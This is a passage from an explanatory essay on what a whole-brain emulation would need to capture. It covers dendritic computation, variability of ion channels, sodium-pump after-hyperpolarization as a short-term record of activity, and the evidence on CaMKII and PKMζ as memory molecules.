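so it moves towards a level *x∞* that depends on the voltage, over a time *τ* that also depends on the voltage. The voltage controls the gates and the gates control the voltage, and this feedback produces the spike. The voltage and the gates are state variables, which the computer can work out for itself once the emulation is running. An experimenter needs to measure *x∞* and *τ* only once for each type of channel. The hard part is *ḡ*, because it can differ from one cell to the next and from one part of a cell to another.

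A compartment model gives each small piece of the neuron its own copy of these equations and lets current flow between neighbours. For piece *i*,

*C dVᵢ/dt = −Σ gₖ (Vᵢ − Eₖ) + Σ gᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ*

The new term adds up the current from each neighbouring piece *j*. The coupling *gᵢⱼ* is larger when the connection between the pieces is short and thick.

Oujbara and colleagues modelled a neuron as two compartments, a cell body and a dendrite, and varied the coupling between them. When the coupling was weak, the two behaved almost independently, and spikes in the cell body barely affected the dendrite. When it was very strong, their voltages moved together and the neuron acted as a single unit. They place realistic couplings for this cell type between those extremes, where each part influences the other, so merging the two would lose some of the neuron's behaviour. More detailed models use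 many more compartments, such as the rat neuron with 191 dendritic compartments in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*.

### What dendrites compute

A typical point neuron adds up its inputs. In a real dendrite, the effect of one input depends on activity at nearby synapses, largely because of NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the local voltage is already raised. If several neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time, the first inputs raise the voltage, the NMDA receptors pass more current, and the voltage rises further. With enough input, this produces an NMDA spike, a local event that can last for tens of milliseconds. The same number of inputs scattered across the cell might have much less effect. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*,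 report that a simulated human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron.

Dendrites also produce calcium spikes, in which voltage-sensitive calcium channels open. In the large pyramidal neurons of layer 5, these are long events in the apical dendrite, the thick branch that rises towards the surface of the brain. In some human neurons in layers 2 and 3, calcium spikes are strongest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and weaker when it is larger. Shapira and colleagues explain that such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or. A point neuron that adds two excitatory inputs and fires above a threshold can't do this, because if either input alone makes it fire, both together will too.

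### How large a network matches one neuron

One way to measure this complexity is to train an artificial neural network to predict a neuron's output and see how large the network has to be. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat. They fed the model random patterns of synaptic input and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. They also tried simpler targets:

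| Simulated target | Smallest network reported to match it well |
|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | One hidden unit |
| One dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses | One layer of 4 units |
| Whole layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units |
| Whole layer 5 neuron | Seven layers of 128 units |

The published version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to match the full neuron. Removing the NMDA receptors eliminated most of the need for that depth. It also left synapses in the outermost part of the apical dendrite with almost no influence on the cell's spikes. But even without those receptors, the single unit that had matched the point neuron could not match the cell, so the cell's shape and other channels must also contribute to its complexity.

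This is good evidence that a simple point neuron is a poor substitute for a cortical pyramidal cell, but weaker evidence about how much an emulation has to record. As Beniaguev and colleagues point out, the network's size is only an upper limit, because a better design might be much smaller. Their network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched its accuracy in predicting spikes with about 50,000, or about 8,000 in a version that first added up neighbouring inputs as a dendritic branch might. Their model needed around 20 internal variables that decay over time, plus a decaying trace for each input, whereas the detailed model solves thousands of equations. It still had to combine its inputs nonlinearly, and performance dropped considerably when they simplified that step.

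The target in both cases was a simulated cell, so the results depend on how well it represents a living one. Random input may also bring out abilities that a brain seldom uses. The researchers' institute, ELSC, accepts in *In the Spotlight* that future work must determine which of these abilities the brain uses.

A neuron can also perform a complicated computation while storing only simple information. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the first layer of their network, which corresponds to the synapses, while the deeper layers stay fixed. If so, an emulation would need the right model of how a layer 5 cortical neuron processes its inputs, but much of that model could come from studying other layer 5 neurons.

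A model can also score well on these tests while making errors that matter. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, with inputs like those it might receive as an animal runs around a circular track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage below threshold, but it missed the small, sharp bumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites, which had a disproportionate effect on when the cell fired. To predict these bumps, Kim and colleagues needed several separate dendritic units, each with its own dynamics. The usual measure of spike prediction, which Beniaguev and colleagues had also used, did not reveal the error, because a neuron is silent most of the time and a model gets most of its score by predicting silence.

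A small network might still replace the compartments if it passed stricter tests. It would be a simulation of the neuron, because its internal units would not correspond to channels or branches, but a brain model made of such networks could count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons. The main obstacle is learning. Calcium entering through NMDA receptors starts the changes that strengthen a synapse, so an emulation that learns must represent roughly what is happening in each part of the dendrite. A network trained only to predict the voltage and spikes at the cell body does not provide that information.

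### Learning that changes the cell's excitability

Experience can also change a neuron's channels. A neuron's intrinsic excitability is how readily it fires for a given input, apart from the effects of its synapses. Lasting changes in it are called intrinsic plasticity. *Optimization and variability can coexist* describes one cause, which is feedback from a neuron's electrical activity to the number of channels it has of each type. The axon initial segment, a short stretch near the cell body that is dense with sodium channels and is where spikes usually begin, can also change. Its length and position can shift with the neuron's activity over hours or days, which makes the neuron fire more or less readily.

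Josselyn's group made random amygdala cells in mice more excitable, and the results suggest that excitability helps determine which cells join a memory. In this experiment, excitability can't have held the memory's content, because the group raised it before the mice had heard the tone they would learn to fear. An emulation that copied the results of the training could reproduce the memory without a record of why those cells were chosen. It would still need some differences in excitability to store future memories in different cells, but those differences might not have to match the original brain's.

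Changes in excitability that follow learning are harder to dismiss. Uytiepo and colleagues found that tagged cells in CA1 were harder to excite a week after fear training. This could affect how easily the mouse recalls the memory, or keep the same cells from joining the next one. A single excitability value for each cell could not specify which of its thousands of inputs belonged to the memory, but separate values for each dendritic branch could hold more information. As evidence for plasticity beyond synapses, Spieler and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Losonczy and colleagues, who found that activity can change how strongly an individual branch drives the cell body. A branch could then record a group of inputs that had arrived together. The strongest challenge to the idea that excitability only selects cells comes from the Purkinje cell experiments by Johansson and colleagues, in which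 the record of a learned interval seemed to lie inside the cell. These experiments do not establish that channel numbers hold the record.

Because this evidence does not entirely rule out content, it is safer for a builder to record at least one measure of excitability per neuron.

### Many settings, one rhythm

The main argument against copying channels in detail is degeneracy, meaning that different sets of cellular parameters can produce the same activity. The best-known evidence for degeneracy comes from the same lobster simulations that showed the importance of channels. Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six versions with different numbers of channels, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They compared 15 features of the resulting rhythms, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, with the same features in 99 real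 lobsters. In 452,516 of the circuits, every feature was within the range found in the real lobsters.

These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength tested. If real circuits are this flexible, the builder of an emulation could use any set of values that works instead of measuring the original ones. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an animal may regulate the output of the whole circuit more tightly than any single channel or synapse.

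Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can establish how real circuits are built. But measurements support the basic claim. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems of Crabs*, reports that channel conductances in the same identifiable neuron vary two- to six-fold between crabs.

Degeneracy allows different combinations of values to work, but nearly 98% of the simulated circuits failed the test, so the values have to suit one another. Averaging the values for each cell type may not work. Marder describes an earlier study of 164 model neurons that all fired one spike per burst despite having very different sodium and potassium conductances. A model neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes per burst. A builder might do better to use a complete set of values from one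 real cell of the right type.

Errors in neurons' own conductances may also do more damage than errors in their synapses. Fournier and colleagues made 100 models of the pyloric network that had different conductances but similar rhythms, then changed the conductances at random. All 100 were more easily disrupted by changes to the neurons' own (intrinsic) conductances than by changes to the synaptic ones. Each model had 27 intrinsic conductances and only seven synaptic ones, which may explain part of the gap. The pyloric network also generates a rhythm, and a circuit that stores memories could depend much more on its synapses. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that modellers who get the synapses right can be careless about everything else.

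### When conditions change

Circuits that look alike under one set of conditions may behave differently under another. Crabs are useful for testing this because their body temperature follows the sea's and every channel's speed depends on temperature. In recordings that Marder describes, warming the crab's pyloric circuit from 7°C to 23°C made the rhythm faster but kept its three-part pattern in virtually every animal. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace and heated them above 23°C. Some preparations sped up, some slowed down, and many stopped.

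An animal's history affected the temperature at which its rhythm failed. Crabs kept in warm water for three or four weeks had more robust rhythms at high temperatures. In wild-caught crabs from 2006 and 2016, activity had stopped completely by 31°C, but in crabs from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, it was still robust at that temperature. At 11°C, the laboratory's usual temperature, all of them appeared normal. Marder also reports that bathing the circuit in extra potassium changed it for many hours, and that the changes became visible only when something else disturbed the circuit.

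An emulation doesn't have to get hot, so its builder could ignore temperature. Neuromodulators are a more serious problem because they change the properties of channels and synapses throughout normal life. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes circuits made by connecting living neurons through a computer, so the researchers knew some of the settings exactly. The same modulation could affect two similar-looking rhythms differently, depending on how the circuits produced them. An emulation fitted only to a calm, waking brain might therefore go wrong under stress or in sleep, even if it matched every recording used to build it.

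Recent modelling suggests that this divergence is common but not inevitable. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* reports that model neurons with different conductances can respond in qualitatively different ways when the surrounding potassium changes, though some still behave alike. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* simulates neurons that have different channels but fire similarly, and that adjust those channels to keep calcium near a target. An abrupt change in neuromodulation interfered with this adjustment. When the neuromodulation was under feedback control, the neurons could all switch reliably from steady firing to bursting. An emulation might therefore work with inexact channel numbers if it included the feedback that corrects them.

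### Per type, per cell or per compartment

The evidence supports modelling different properties at different levels of detail. The kinds of channel a neuron can have, how fast they open, and where they are usually placed can probably be set per cell type. Each neuron needs its own dendrite shape, but a structural scan would already contain it. Excitability should also be set separately for each cell, because experience changes it. A builder could start with a working set of channel values for the cell type and adjust it until the neuron was as excitable as the original.

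An emulation would need separate channel counts for every compartment only if individual branches often store information or if no general rule predicts where channels go. It will probably still have to compute voltages in separate compartments, at least for neurons such as cortical pyramidal cells, but it can do that without measuring each one. Cells with simpler dendrites could have simpler models.

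Even one excitability value per neuron would be difficult to obtain from a preserved brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures very little about the distribution of ion channels. They see more promise in expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and which can keep labels attached to particular proteins. Recordings made before death could also help, depending on where the electrode sits. Oujbara and colleagues tried to reconstruct the cell-body voltage of their simulated two-compartment neuron from recordings of its dendrite. Their method missed every spike when it had no data from the cell body. When it was also given the cell-body voltage at 5% of the time points, it recovered all the spikes and estimated two of the main conductances to within 0.1%, though it already had the correct equations.

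## Ion pumps and ion concentrations as a short-term record of activity

A neuron's excitability can also change within seconds, with no change in its channels or synapses. During a long burst of spikes, sodium builds up inside the cell, and the cell may need a minute to pump it out. Until then, the neuron is usually harder to fire. The leftover sodium is therefore a rough record of the cell's recent activity. Most models of neurons lack this record, and *Simple models including energy and spike constraints reproduce complex activity patterns* notes that surprisingly few include the pump and its electrical effect.

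### How the pump carries a current

Every animal cell has sodium-potassium pumps. For each molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, that a pump uses, it moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in. Each ion carries one positive charge, so every cycle removes one net positive charge from the cell. This small outward current lowers the cell's voltage.

At rest, the pump runs just fast enough to remove the sodium that leaks in. Spikes let in much more. The higher concentration speeds up the pump and increases its current, so when the burst ends, the voltage drops below its resting level and recovers only as the extra sodium leaves. This dip is called an after-hyperpolarization. (Potassium channels can also cause one, though it is often much shorter.)

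Megwa, Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal dynamics of Na/K pump mediated memory traces*, added a pump to a model of a fly's motor neuron, a cell that drives muscle. If *N* is the concentration of sodium inside the cell, the pump's current is

*Iₚ = Iₘₐₓ / (1 + exp((H − N) / s))*

where *Iₘₐₓ* is the current at full speed, *H* is the sodium concentration at which the pump runs at half speed, and *s* controls how gradually the current rises with sodium. The concentration follows

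*dN/dt = (J − 3Iₚ) / (F × vol)*

where *J* is the sodium current coming in through channels, *vol* is the volume in which the sodium collects, and *F* is Faraday's constant, which converts an amount of ions into electric charge. The factor of three is there because the pump removes three sodium ions for each net charge it moves.

In the model, *Iₘₐₓ* is 75 picoamperes (pA), *H* is 40 millimoles per litre (mM) and *s* is 10 mM. The resting sodium concentration is almost exactly 40 mM, so the pump runs at half speed and carries 37.5 pA. It removes sodium at three times that rate, 112.5 pA, which balances the leak. If a burst of spikes raises the concentration to 45 mM, the pump current rises to 75 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 46.7 pA. Dividing the extra 9.2 pA by the membrane's leak conductance of about 5 nanosiemens gives a fall in voltage of nearly 2 millivolts.

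The pump now removes about 140 pA of sodium while about 112 pA is still leaking in, so only a net 28 pA reduces the excess. In this cell's volume, that lowers the concentration by about half a millimole per litre each second, and the fall slows as the excess shrinks. The excess halves every six or seven seconds, which agrees with the half-life of the after-hyperpolarization in the full simulation. The recovery is slow because two large flows nearly cancel, not because any process in the equations is slow in itself.

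Excitability took even longer to recover than the voltage. Before a five-second burst, a brief test pulse made the model neuron fire eight spikes. After the burst, the same pulse produced no spikes until 36 seconds had passed, and it did not produce eight again until 52 seconds. By then, the voltage and sodium concentration appeared to be back to normal. When Megwa and colleagues held sodium constant, there was no after-hyperpolarization. They chose the model's pump settings instead of measuring them in a cell, but report similar behaviour over a wide range of settings.

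### Fly larvae, tadpoles and newborn mice

In *Spike integration and cellular memory in a rhythmic network*, Pulver and Griffith (2010) passed current into the motor neurons of fly larvae for up to five seconds. After one neuron fired vigorously, its voltage dropped by about 20 millivolts and took 15 to 20 seconds to recover.

Several results suggested that the pump caused the dip. The dip disappeared when a drug blocked the sodium channels, so it depended on spikes. It did not require calcium from outside the cell, which many potassium channels of this kind would need. The membrane's resistance also stayed the same, whereas opening channels would have lowered it. Ouabain, a poison that blocks the pump, abolished the dip, and a faulty pump gene greatly reduced it.

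The size of the dip was proportional to the number of spikes, whether the neuron had fired steadily or in bursts, so Pulver and Griffith call it a spike counter. The lower voltage also made available a set of potassium channels that are mostly inactive in a resting cell. For up to five seconds after a series of bursts, these channels delayed the neuron's first spike. Earlier researchers had recorded from silent cells and concluded that the channels had no effect on spike timing in this type of neuron. Someone fitting an emulation to recordings of resting neurons could make the same mistake.

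Larvae with faulty pumps in their motor neurons crawled more slowly. This is weak evidence that crawling depends on the after-hyperpolarization, because the faulty gene also made the neurons respond more strongly to input.

Tadpoles provide better evidence about behaviour. Zhang and Sillar (2012), in *Short-Term Memory of Motor Network Performance*, recorded swimming signals from the nerves of immobilised frog tadpoles. Shorter rests between swims made the next swim shorter, and the relationship was nearly linear for rests of about 1 to 30 seconds. Many spinal cord neurons had an after-hyperpolarization following a swim, averaging 4.4 millivolts and lasting 49 seconds. Blocking the pump, either with ouabain or by removing potassium from the surrounding fluid, abolished the after-hyperpolarization and made the swims longer. Freely moving tadpoles also swam for longer in ouabain. With prolonged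 exposure to ouabain, swimming nearly stopped, presumably because the ion gradients had run down.

In *Computer simulations of a dynamic sodium pump-mediated hyperpolarization and short-term motor memory*, Heitler, Hachoumi and colleagues (2025) simulated the core of the tadpole swimming circuit with four neurons. Without pumps, the model swam indefinitely at a constant rate. With pumps in two of the neurons, it gradually slowed and stopped after about 30 seconds, and a second swim started soon afterwards was shorter. The researchers had adjusted the pump to give a realistic after-hyperpolarization, and living tadpoles have other ways to end a swim, so the simulation shows that the pump can produce this behaviour, but not how much of the real behaviour it accounts for.

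The neurons that generate the swimming rhythm normally show no after-hyperpolarization, but one appears if experimenters block the h-current, a current that grows when the voltage falls. In the model, the h-current reduced the after-hyperpolarization in these cells from 12.5 millivolts to 1.8. The open h-channels also weakened incoming signals, and the model needed extra stimulation to start a second swim. A neuron can therefore appear to be back at rest while earlier activity still affects its response to input.

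The effect also occurs in mammals. Picton, Nascimento and colleagues (2017), in *Sodium Pumps Mediate Activity-Dependent Changes in Mammalian Motor Networks*, removed spinal cords from newborn mice and stimulated a sensory nerve root to produce the rhythm of walking. Bouts that began 15 seconds after the previous stimulation were 36% shorter than bouts that began after two minutes. In ouabain, the second of two closely spaced bouts was not shorter than the first. In slices of spinal cord, 52 of 126 motor neurons had an after-hyperpolarization of about 5 millivolts that lasted 77 seconds on average. The slices were at about 20°C, so the timing may differ at body temperature.

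### Forrest's claim about information processing

Forrest (2014), in *The sodium-potassium pump is an information processing element in brain computation*, argues that in some neurons the pump takes part directly in computation, as well as maintaining the ion gradients. The main example is the Purkinje cell of the cerebellum. On this account, the cell's internal sodium records how much it has fired, and the pump converts that record into silences lasting seconds or longer. About 40 Purkinje cells inhibit each target cell, so a silence in some of them could let the target fire. Forrest speculates that different combinations of silent and active Purkinje cells could hold sensory information for seconds or minutes.

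The experiments do not fully establish this claim. In *The Sodium-Potassium Pump Controls the Intrinsic Firing of the Cerebellar Purkinje Neuron*, Forrest, Wall and colleagues (2012) recorded from slices of rat cerebellum in ouabain and reproduced the recordings with a detailed model. In the model, the pump determined whether the cell fired steadily, fired in bursts or fell silent. But in *Intracellular calcium dynamics permit a Purkinje neuron model to perform toggle and gain computations* (2014), Forrest accepts that the full three-part pattern probably does not occur in a living animal, because the cell's normal input stops the bursts. Long silences still occur, and Forrest hypothesizes that the pump causes them. None of this work shows that the silences carry information the animal uses.

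Stronger examples come from outside motor circuits. Touch-sensing neurons in the leech fire longer bursts when something moves faster across the skin, but they adjust to the range of speeds they have recently encountered. In experiments Forrest describes, blocking the pump prevented this adjustment. *Prolonged Intracellular Na+ Dynamics Govern Electrical Activity* (Zylbertal, Kahan and colleagues, 2015) examines mitral cells in the accessory olfactory bulb, which processes chemical signals between animals. These cells can keep firing after a brief stimulus because they remove sodium slowly, and the high sodium also slows the removal of calcium (Robinson, 2015, *Short Stimulus, Long Response*). Humans do not use this olfactory structure, but the result shows that leftover sodium can prolong firing in some cells even though it suppresses firing in the spinal cord.

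The evidence is more disputed in the cortex and hippocampus, which matter most for human memory. *An interaction between PRRT2 and Na+/K+ ATPase* attributes most of the long after-hyperpolarization in neurons there to the pump, and a small early part to calcium-dependent potassium channels. *The Molecular Basis for the Calcium-Dependent Slow Afterhyperpolarization* instead attributes an after-hyperpolarization lasting 3 to 20 seconds in hippocampal neurons to calcium-dependent potassium channels. An emulation would need to track a slowly changing ion concentration under either account, but the accounts differ on which ion matters more.

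Forrest also reports a counterexample in which blocking a substantial share of the pumps in rat motor neurons hardly changed the cells' firing. *The electrogenicity of the Na+/K+-ATPase poses challenges for computation* (2025) modelled the cells that produce an electric fish's signals and found that the pump's current could disrupt those signals, so the fish might need countermeasures that use extra energy. A pump that moved equal charge in both directions would maintain the gradients more efficiently. If the current affects when a neuron fires, an emulation needs to include that effect, whether or not the current evolved for a purpose.

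One cell's sodium record, like a single excitability value, cannot show which synapses were active. A network of such cells could store more information, as Forrest suggests, but the best evidence so far is that the sodium record adjusts the length, rate or sensitivity of a response.

### Different pumps in different cells

The pump's main component, the α subunit, comes in several forms. *Mechanism of Rescue of Na+,K+-ATPase Function in Neurological Disease* (2026) describes α1 as present in most tissues, α2 as specific to glia within the nervous system, and α3 as mainly neuronal. α3 binds sodium less readily, so it has spare capacity when the cell is at rest. According to *From Stress to Neurodegeneration* (2026), it is more abundant in neurons that fire often. *Bimodal modulation of short-term motor memory via dynamic sodium pumps* (Hachoumi, Rensner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes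 pumps that help set the resting voltage from "dynamic" pumps that normally respond only to intense firing.

A neuron's type may not be enough to predict its pumps. Zhang and Sillar found the long after-hyperpolarization in 39 of 67 tadpole motor neurons, and the cells with and without it had similar electrical resistance and firing thresholds. Picton and colleagues stained one class of mouse interneuron for α3 and found it in 31 of 41 cells, mostly around the cell body and the start of the axon. Some of this variation may come from neuromodulators rather than the number of pumps. In the mouse, dopamine made the after-hyperpolarization about 60% longer, and without dopamine, ouabain no longer had a significant effect on the speed of the walking rhythm. Heitler and colleagues report that different serotonin receptors can strengthen or weaken the after-hyperpolarization in tadpoles.

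The mix of pump subunits can also change the resting sodium concentration. In simulations of astrocytes, a type of glial cell, *Cellular and subcellular heterogeneity of astrocytic Na⁺ homeostasis* (2026) predicts 11.8 mM with one pairing of subunits and 22.3 mM with another, for the same number of pumps and the same inflow.

Mutations in *ATP1A3*, the gene for α3, cause serious movement disorders, including rapid-onset dystonia-parkinsonism and alternating hemiplegia of childhood. Rapid-onset dystonia-parkinsonism occurs without the loss of dopamine neurons typical of Parkinson's disease, according to *From Stress to Neurodegeneration*, so at least some of the harm probably comes from living cells that work badly. *Increased excitability and synaptic transmission of GABAergic neurons* (2026) reports that inhibitory neurons grown from the cells of a patient with alternating hemiplegia had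 a smaller pump current and were more excitable than normal.

These diseases show that the brain needs working α3 pumps. They are weak evidence about whether it needs the short-term record, because the same mutations impair ordinary maintenance of the gradients. They also don't imply that a scan must measure every pump, since one setting for the whole brain could represent the mutation, as with the COMT variant.

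### What an emulation would have to track

Tracking internal sodium adds one slow state variable to each compartment, and level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale already includes ion concentrations. The pump's response to sodium can probably be modeled as a fixed rule for each form of the protein. It is harder to decide how many pumps of each form to give each cell, because neurons of the same class differ so much.

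A simpler model might work for some cells. In the fly, the after-hyperpolarization depends on the number of spikes and hardly at all on their pattern, so a point neuron could approximate it with a variable that rises at each spike and decays over several seconds. This would miss sodium that enters through synapses, as well as sodium's effects apart from driving the pump. As sodium accumulates, its reversal potential falls, which weakens the currents it carries. When Heitler and colleagues held the reversal potential constant, their model tadpole kept swimming for at least 200 seconds, even though the pump was active. In simulations of other neurons, *The Slow Dynamics of Intracellular Sodium Concentration Increase the Time Window of Neuronal Integration* found that high sodium could also change the size of synaptic responses, much as a temporary weakening of the synapse would.

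One sodium value for a whole neuron may also be too coarse. Pulver and Griffith expect sodium to build up most in small neurons and in narrow parts of larger ones, so the concentration could be high in a thin dendrite but normal in the cell body. The pump also responds to potassium outside the cell, which many models hold constant. Tracking that potassium would add a variable for the fluid around each group of cells.

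An emulation that left out ion pumps and changes in ion concentrations would respond to some inputs as if its neurons had been resting. The clearest errors would be in spinal circuits, which an emulation of the brain alone would not include. The cerebellum would be a concern if Forrest is right. For the cortex, a builder could test how much changes in sodium matter by running the same model with the sodium concentration fixed and then free to change. Until someone does this, it is safer to include the changes.

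Losing the ion gradients at preservation would probably do little harm. The effects in these experiments fade within a minute or two, so an emulation started at resting concentrations would lose only a very recent record of activity. Long-term memories also survive circulatory arrest. The builder would not need to know the original concentrations, because a model with suitable pumps and leaks settles at its own resting levels, as the model by Megwa and colleagues did.

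The preserved tissue would still need to show, or let us infer, which pumps each neuron had. If experience can alter a pump for a long time, the tissue might also need to show the pumps' chemical state. Forrest describes a possible case in the leech, where serotonin slows the pump in touch neurons and more spikes then get through to the next cell, and counts this as a form of learning. If such a change outlasted the serotonin, restoring the right number of pumps would not be enough to restore what the animal had learned.

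## The view that synaptic proteins and actin must be captured

Synapses, like ion pumps, may have a chemical state that affects how they respond later. A synapse's strength depends on how many receptors are in its membrane, which proteins hold them there, which of those proteins carry chemical tags, and how much actin supports it. On this view, an emulation must record some of this molecular state as well as the synapse's strength, because two synapses could be equally strong now but differ in how easily they change later. An emulation that copied only the strengths would then have the original person's knowledge but learn and forget differently.

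### Proteins last days, but memories last years

Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only a few days. After a month, less than 2% of the original molecules are left if the half-life is five days, and about 0.003% if it is two. In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it.

Crick suggested that molecules could preserve a pattern by interacting, even as individual molecules are replaced. Suppose a synaptic protein works in pairs, and both members of each pair carry a chemical tag if the synapse is strong. When one member wears out, a new, untagged copy takes its place. If an enzyme tags the new copy only when its partner has a tag, a tagged pair becomes fully tagged again, while an untagged pair stays untagged.

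This kind of feedback can give a synapse two stable states. As a simple illustration, let *P* be the fraction of a protein's copies that carry the tag:

*dP/dt = aP²(1 − P) − bP*

The first term is the rate of tagging, which requires an untagged copy and two tagged neighbours. The second is the rate at which turnover and other enzymes remove tags. If *b* is 0.16 times *a*, *P* falls to zero if it starts below 0.2 and settles at 0.8 if it starts above 0.2. A brief, strong signal that pushes *P* past 0.2 therefore switches the synapse on, and it stays on despite ordinary turnover.

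An emulation doesn't have this problem, because a number stored in a computer does not wear out. It could keep its synaptic strengths without any of the molecules that maintain them in a living brain. If a synapse has only two stable states, a builder needs to know which one it is in, not how many tagged molecules it has. The builder wouldn't need to measure the state separately if the synapse's strength revealed it. A maintenance molecule therefore matters to an emulation mainly if it affects how the synapse will change.

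### CaMKII as a switch

The oldest candidate for such a switch is CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. It typically consists of 12 units arranged in two rings. When calcium enters a synapse, it activates some of the units, and an active unit can attach a phosphate to its neighbour, which then stays active after the calcium has gone. John Lisman proposed in 1985 that an enzyme of this type could store a memory, because its active units would keep activating new units as old ones wore out.

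Recent experiments suggest that CaMKII has a different role. Tullis, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII*, argue that the enzyme starts LTP by binding to GluN2B, a part of the NMDA receptor, and not by adding phosphates to other proteins. *LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII* (2024) reports that the enzyme's activity is unnecessary for the first five minutes of LTP, then necessary for a short period, and unnecessary again from about 15 minutes onward. *CaMKII autophosphorylation is the only enzymatic event required for synaptic memory* (2024) concludes that the phosphates CaMKII attaches to itself matter to lasting LTP only because they help it stay bound to GluN2B.

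One mutation used to reach these conclusions was supposed to disable the enzyme without affecting its binding to GluN2B, but it also reduces that binding, according to *The CaMKII D135N mutation blocks kinase activity and reduces GluN2B binding* (2026). However, only one of the three studies that challenged the old account of how LTP starts relied on this mutation.

Experiments on behaviour also suggest that CaMKII helps to form memories more than to keep them. Khalaf and Gräff (2016), in *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, report that interfering with CaMKII in mice during the first week after fear training prevented a long-lasting memory, but interfering later did not. An emulation would therefore need to reproduce how CaMKII turns a burst of calcium into a change in synaptic strength during learning. It might not need the enzyme's state at each synapse,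 unless the amount bound to GluN2B turned out to predict how long a change would last.

### The dispute over PKMζ

Protein kinase M-zeta (PKMζ) is another enzyme that attaches phosphates. Most related enzymes have a section that switches them off, but PKMζ lacks this section, so it is active as soon as a cell makes it. Strong stimulation makes neurons produce more PKMζ, which increases the number of AMPA receptors at synapses.

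The case that the enzyme PKMζ maintains memories began with ZIP, a drug designed to block it. In *Storage of Spatial Information by the Maintenance Mechanism of LTP* (2006), Pastalkova, Serrano and colleagues put rats on a slowly rotating platform and shocked them whenever they entered one sector of the room. The rats learned to walk away from that sector. Twenty-two hours after training, the researchers injected ZIP into the hippocampus. Two hours later, the treated rats explored the platform as if they had never been there, while rats injected with salt water still avoided the shock sector.

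The treated rats still had no memory of the sector a week after an injection, when the ZIP was gone, but they could learn to avoid it again. ZIP also erased a month-old memory. In other rats, it reversed LTP that was 22 hours old without weakening synapses that had not undergone LTP.

Alzforum's *Memory Molecule to Relinquish Star Status?* describes two groups' reports in 2013 that mice without the gene for PKMζ could remember normally. The mice from Richard Huganir's laboratory had normal hippocampal LTP and did well in tests of fear and spatial memory. Robert Messing's mice also did well at recognising objects, learning movements and remembering drug rewards. More damagingly, ZIP still erased a memory of a cocaine reward in mice that had no PKMζ for it to block.

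ZIP must therefore also act on something else. *aPKC in neuronal differentiation, maturation and function* cites a study in which ZIP suppressed neural activity about as much as the anaesthetic lidocaine. In another, both ZIP and a scrambled version used as a control could kill neurons in a dish. Cell death can't easily explain the rat results, since the scrambled version did not erase the rats' memories and the treated rats could still learn. But after 2013, experiments using ZIP alone could no longer show that PKMζ stores memories.

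Todd Sacktor and André Fenton, who had led the ZIP experiments, replied that another enzyme might take over in mice that lack PKMζ. The likely substitute was its close relative PKCι/λ, which ZIP also blocks. Neither Huganir's nor Messing's group had found more PKCι/λ in their mice, but both had measured it in the whole brain, of which the hippocampus makes up only about 5%. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2016) did find an increase in the hippocampus.

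They also tested the reply directly, with a short strand of DNA that stops cells from making PKMζ. The strand blocked both late LTP and long-term spatial memory in normal mice, which it should not have done if those mice didn't need the enzyme. It had no effect on mice without the PKMζ gene, so it was probably not just harming the cells. A drug against PKCι/λ disrupted LTP and memory only in the mice that lacked PKMζ.

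One remaining objection was that deleting the gene in adult mice also left LTP intact, although adults would have less time to adapt. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, found that adults adapt too. After they deleted the gene in adult mice and trained the animals, PKMζ was at about 25% of its normal level and PKCι/λ at about 400%.

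They then removed both enzymes from the hippocampus. LTP faded within one or two hours, whereas it lasted for at least three when only PKMζ was missing. During a training session, the eight mice without either enzyme learned to avoid a shock zone as well as eight controls did, but they did not remember it the next day. Because the enzymes were missing before training began, the mice may have failed either to form a lasting memory or to keep one.

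### How KIBRA might hold PKMζ in place

The theory has to explain how PKMζ, which lasts only hours or days, can maintain a memory for longer, and how it strengthens only some of a neuron's synapses. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) propose that a second protein, KIBRA, marks the active synapses and holds PKMζ there. They used two drugs, ζ-stat and K-ZAP, that stop the two proteins from binding.

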